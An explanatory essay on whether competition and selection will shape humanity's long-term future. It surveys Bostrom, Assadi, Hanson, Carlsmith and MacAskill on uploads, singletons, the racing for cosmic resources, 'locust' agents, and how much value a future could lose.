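These pleasures evolved, but Bostrom argues that further evolution could remove them, because human tastes no longer fit the human environment. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, but few men do. People can keep such habits because humans breed slowly and economies have grown faster than populations. Uploads could copy themselves immediately. A million uploads that doubled their number every week would become about a billion after ten weeks. Even if the economy doubled in the same period, average income would fall by a factor of about 500, and before long only uploads that spent everything on work and copying could pay for the computers they run on.

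Play and art might survive as advertisements. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is fit enough to carry it, and wit may show the quality of a mind. Bostrom doubts that much play or art would survive this way, because uploads do not need mates, auditors could inspect a mind directly, and an upload could show off its wealth by destroying property in public just as well as by writing poetry.

He says only that there is no strong reason to rule out either future. The first depends on whether efficient modules would be conscious, which nobody knows. He also concedes that modules might work best in groups about as complex as a human mind.

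Bostrom would call the result a disaster even if conscious, playful agents survived. If they kept the solar system while fitter rivals took the other hundred billion or more stars in the galaxy, they would lose nothing they owned. Bostrom still counts the rivals' share as a loss, because the conscious agents would have made better use of it. Someone who cares only about those who already exist can reject that reasoning, which removes most of the estimated loss.

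### The case for a singleton

To stop such competitors from ever arising, a society would have to ban nearly all experimentation and self-improvement. Some people alive today would also gladly copy themselves and give up leisure if they could. Bostrom therefore prefers to change the incentives. If an upload that outsources its mind earns 12 and one that keeps its mind earns 10, a tax of 3 on outsourcing cuts the first upload's earnings to 9 and gives the advantage to the one that keeps its mind.

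If only one country did this, selection within it would favour whole minds, but the country would grow more slowly than its rivals and eventually fall far behind them. Bostrom concludes that if competition leads towards such a future, only a singleton could prevent it, because a singleton has no rivals. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that everyone enforces.

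A free market may not make this unnecessary, even though people who value conscious minds could spend their own money on them. These people might be robbed by more productive rivals, their descendants might stop caring, and each person has a reason to leave the expense to the others, like the farmers on Alexander's lake.

### Futures that almost no one would have chosen

Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for the general pattern in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His main example is the spread of agriculture. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers became more numerous and usually won fights over land with hunter-gatherers. But early farmers were less well nourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers. Nobody decided that the world should take up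 farming, and no one at the time could have organised people to refuse it.

The definition does not require the outcome to be bad. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi explains that the test is what people would have wanted beforehand, since their descendants may have adapted to the result and approve of it. Agriculture, for example, made life worse for thousands of years, but it also led to societies in which most people are richer and live longer than nearly everyone before them. Foragers who voted against farming would unknowingly have voted against those societies too.

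The past two centuries do not look much like an evolutionary future. People have small families, and many governments restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer. Hanson calls this period a "dream time", in which economic growth outpaces population growth and people can make choices that do not help them compete. Assadi thinks it may end. If technology eventually approaches its physical limits, growth will slow, population may catch up, and competition will have time to select among the remaining practices.

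He names three conditions, any one of which could in principle prevent an evolutionary future:

- **World government.** A single government could ban practices that win in competition but that people do not want. It would have to last, since one that broke up after a million years would have covered only a small part of the time available.
- **Strong coordination between many powers.** Countries restricted the gases that destroy the ozone layer without a world government. In future, rivals might jointly build machines to enforce their treaties, but each would have to trust the other's engineers. In a 2015 programming contest, the winner wrote an arms-inspection program that looked harmless but would have accepted objects with very little nuclear material as warheads.
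- **Strong defensive advantage.** If defence is much easier than attack, a group can ignore its competitors. Some Andaman Islanders stayed hunter-gatherers because farmers could not reach them by sea.

If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three are missing, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no defensive advantage)

where each later probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. With even odds at each step, the minimum is 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, someone has to be about 80 per cent confident in each of the three. Assadi does not offer figures of his own, and uses the formula to show how much confidence it takes to dismiss the possibility. The word "inevitable" carries a lot of weight, though. If unrestrained competition led somewhere unwanted only half the time, the first figure would drop to about 6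 per cent.

### Waste that everyone regrets

Competition can also make the future worse in two ways that call for different remedies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated them in a 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, and thinks *Meditations on Moloch* does not distinguish them well enough.

Carlsmith first sets aside the fact that human workers will not be able to compete with advanced AI. When a parent hires a security guard to protect a child, only the guard needs to be strong. Likewise, AI workers could compete on behalf of human values if developers can align them. Carlsmith asks what could still go wrong if developers do align them.

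Competition could be negative-sum, leaving every participant worse off than they would be under some available alternative. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives the standard example for the distant future. In its scenario, colonists settle a star, build up an economy there and launch ships to the next stars. If nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, the colonists who keep up the highest average speed will eventually be the only ones left at the frontier.

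Suppose stars are 10 light years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light, so each trip takes 20 years. Colonists who spend 100 years at each star before moving on cover about 830 light years in 10,000 years. Those who strip each star's surroundings so they can leave after 50 years cover about 1,430. The second group therefore ends up occupying the frontier, regardless of what most colonists wanted at the start.

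A race between two civilisations for 100 galaxies shows the cost. A slow fleet leaves 90 per cent of each galaxy's matter usable, and a fast fleet, which burns more, leaves 60 per cent. Fleets of equal speed get 50 galaxies each, but a fast fleet gets 80 against a slow one. Measured in galaxies' worth of usable matter, a civilisation ends up with:

| | Rival goes slowly | Rival goes fast |
|---|---|---|
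| **It goes slowly** | 45 | 18 |
| **It goes fast** | 48 | 30 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both civilisations lose a third of what they could have had. Both would welcome an enforceable agreement to go slowly, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilisations would find one.

Any coordination to restrain colonists would have to start early. In a 1998 email discussion of his model, Hanson estimated that the resources needed to catch colonists who slip ahead grow roughly exponentially with their lead. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) also makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. The selection effect also needs many generations of colonists. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* assumes short hops, while *Space races* points out that ships sent directly over very long distances would go through few generations, so evolution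 would influence them less.

### Values that lose

The second problem can arise even when nobody wastes anything by their own standards. It concerns the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano introduced into debates about AI. An agent that wants to create happy lives could compete with one that wants only paperclips by copying everything it does, from mining to war, and then turning the resources it gains into happy lives. If agents with good values can always copy their rivals like this, they have no inherent disadvantage in competition.

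Carlsmith's main counterexample is a "locust", an agent that wants to grow and consume resources as fast as possible and has no further use for them. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. The paperclip-maker would not do this, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, and neither would anyone who wanted to fill the galaxy with happy lives. An agreement to stop burning galaxies would help everyone except the locust, because burning them is already what it wants to do.

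How far this rules out bargaining depends on what the locust wants. In the race for 100 galaxies, an agent that cared only about how many galaxies it held would get 50 if both sides went fast. Its neighbour could offer it 55 on condition that both go slowly, and would then end up with 40.5 galaxies' worth of matter instead of 30. Only an agent that values speed or burning for its own sake has to refuse. Carlsmith admits that choosing such an extreme competitor is slightly unfair.

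Less exotic rivals could have an advantage over agents with good values too. Agents with good values may refuse to lie or kill, have fragile human beings to protect, and stop to ask whether their plans cause suffering. They may also spend time checking that their successors share their values, while a rival that does not care what its successors want can skip the checks. A rival does not have to be a pure locust to benefit, because each step towards wanting power for its own sake may bring a small advantage, and selection can accumulate these steps.

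Since coordination will not remove this disadvantage, the usual answer is to restrict the competition. A government might forbid anyone to create agents with locust-like values, or limit reproduction, weapons and space settlement. Carlsmith finds this frightening and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so they could not overthrow him.

### How much would competition destroy?

One reply is that agents' values could stop affecting how well they compete. Assadi describes an argument, first made by Carl Shulman, that patient agents could compete as hard as anyone until they were safe and only then spend their resources on what they care about. If they spent ten million years growing and the next ten billion supporting good lives, they would lose only about a thousandth of the time. But their values would have to stay the same while they grew, and even a small risk of change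 in each generation adds up over millions of years.

The argument also needs some point at which agents become safe. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, because an attacker has to send weapons over enormous distances while the first arrival needs only a small share of its resources to protect itself. On that estimate, letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value, assuming that all the value is lost if attackers have the advantage and none if defenders do. One reason for doubt, which came up after another commenter's question, is that the most efficient large structures in space may be easy targets, so defending them would take more resources.

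A defensive advantage could end wars over settled galaxies, but it would also make arriving first more valuable, which could intensify the race for empty ones. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light reaches a galaxy a million light years away about 10,000 years before one travelling at 98 per cent. The faster ship needs about 50 per cent more energy, but that may be worthwhile if the winner can then hold the galaxy for ever.

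The commenter listed that race as a separate danger, along with vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. The commenter saw about a 40 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger vacuum decay. Either danger might destroy as much value as the locusts, so the 20 per cent is one person's estimate for one mechanism, not for competition as a whole.

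The winners may also be worth more than the word "locust" implies, and Carlsmith came to regret using it. They would need great intelligence to build spaceships and defeat clever rivals. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, their world would contain a vast amount of consciousness. Cooperation might survive because it is useful, and constant competition might produce as much variety as an ecosystem. But cooperation that survives only because it is useful does not protect the weak, and minds that evolve to fight could suffer greatly. Carlsmith compares the uncertainty to people's mixed feelings about nature, but still thinks unrestrained competition is likely enough to be terrible that nobody should let it continue unchecked.

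When an audience member objected that market competition rewards sellers for giving people what they want, Carlsmith answered that markets serve people in proportion to how much money they have. A market of unconscious machines, some wanting staples and others paperclips, could satisfy every customer and still contain nothing a person would value.

### Falling short without a trap

A future free of ruinous competition could also miss most of its potential. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) compare possible futures with the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They call a future "near-best" if it has at least 90 per cent of the best future's value and "mostly-great" if it has at least 50 per cent. On this scale, extinction is worth zero, and a future is worth 10 per cent if it is as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance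 of extinction.

They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are happy, free and at peace, with almost no suffering among animals or machines. Even this could fall far short of the best possible future, because if more happy lives are better, a galaxy full of them could be billions of times better than one solar system. People may also waste their resources by pursuing achievement and friendship if only conscious pleasure matters, or by filling a galaxy with blissful but idle minds if pleasure isn't what matters.

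Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest treating the value of a future as a product of many such factors. If ten factors each reach 90 per cent of their ideal, the future achieves only about 35 per cent of its possible value, so a society can do well on every factor and still lose most of what was possible.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that a product of numbers between zero and one can never be negative, although a future full of suffering could be worse than no future at all. The model is also very sensitive to the number of factors, since a hundred factors at 90 per cent each multiply to less than 0.003 per cent. And a small percentage can sound bleaker than it is. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that the present world without its pain might also achieve only a tiny fraction of the best possible value, yet it would not be barren.

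In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill expects the future to achieve 5 to 10 per cent of its potential value if humanity survives, up from less than 1 per cent in *What We Owe the Future*. He and Moorhouse list evolutionary forces among several "blockers", but they expect a shortfall even without them, because people may never agree about what is best, or may agree and not care enough to act on it.

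If the middle of MacAskill's range, 7.5 per cent, already includes a 20 per cent chance that competition destroys everything, removing that danger would raise the expected value to about 9.4 per cent of the potential. That would be an enormous gain in absolute terms, but more than 90 per cent of the potential would still be missing. On these figures, most of the loss comes from people choosing the wrong future rather than being unable to choose one.

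Trade between people with different values could recover some of the lost value. One group might want an ordinary utopia in the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants as many happy lives as possible and would be content with the other galaxies. Each could get nearly everything it wanted. Forethought considers such bargains the most likely route to a mostly-great future, but warns that they can fail if some parties extract concessions by threatening to create what others hate, or if so few people hold power that none of them has the right values.

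### The price of control

A singleton could prevent ruinous competition and enforce bargains, but it could also concentrate power in a few hands. Bostrom warns that it might make an oppressive regime global and permanent. Caplan, whom Assadi quotes, adds that a totalitarian world state could let its economy and science stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would see no better way of life abroad. Such a state might have the technical means to stay in power indefinitely.

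Whether setting up a singleton is worth the risk depends mainly on how bad competition would be. Suppose a well-run singleton is worth 100 and a failed one is worth 0, or −50 if it is cruel enough to be worse than extinction. Setting one up is then better than competition only if the chance that it turns out well exceeds the figure in the table.

| Value of a world with unrestrained competition | Chance of success needed if failure is worth 0 | Chance of success needed if failure is worth −50 |
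|---|---|---|
| **80** | 80% | 87% |
| **50** | 50% | 67% |
| **10** | 10% | 40% |

Someone who accepts the commenter's estimate of a 20 per cent loss should want a singleton only if they are at least 80 per cent confident in whoever would run it. That threshold is much lower for someone who expects Bostrom's mindless economy.

Hanson first described the burning of the cosmic commons, but he doubts that shared control would be an improvement. He thinks today's values are still drifting, so he sees little reason to build a world government to preserve them. According to Assadi, Hanson also observes that organisms, firms and legal systems tend to decay as they age. A decaying firm loses its customers to a competitor, but a world government would have no competitors. Assadi adds that if competition has shaped history as strongly as the argument assumes, a deliberate attempt to stop it may well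 fail.

Carlsmith nevertheless concludes that the best futures would need a good deal of restriction, at least on locust-like values. That does not require controlling everything. Democracies let firms compete for customers but forbid them to use private armies, and a similar rule for space could protect each group's territory while leaving the group free to live as it likes.

Restricting the first launches may be most urgent, since another commenter on Carlsmith's talk fears that nobody could recall a probe once it had left. Waiting a century to agree on rules would take only a hundred-millionth of the next ten billion years. Everyone capable of a launch would have to wait, but inspectors would have to watch only one solar system until the first ship left.
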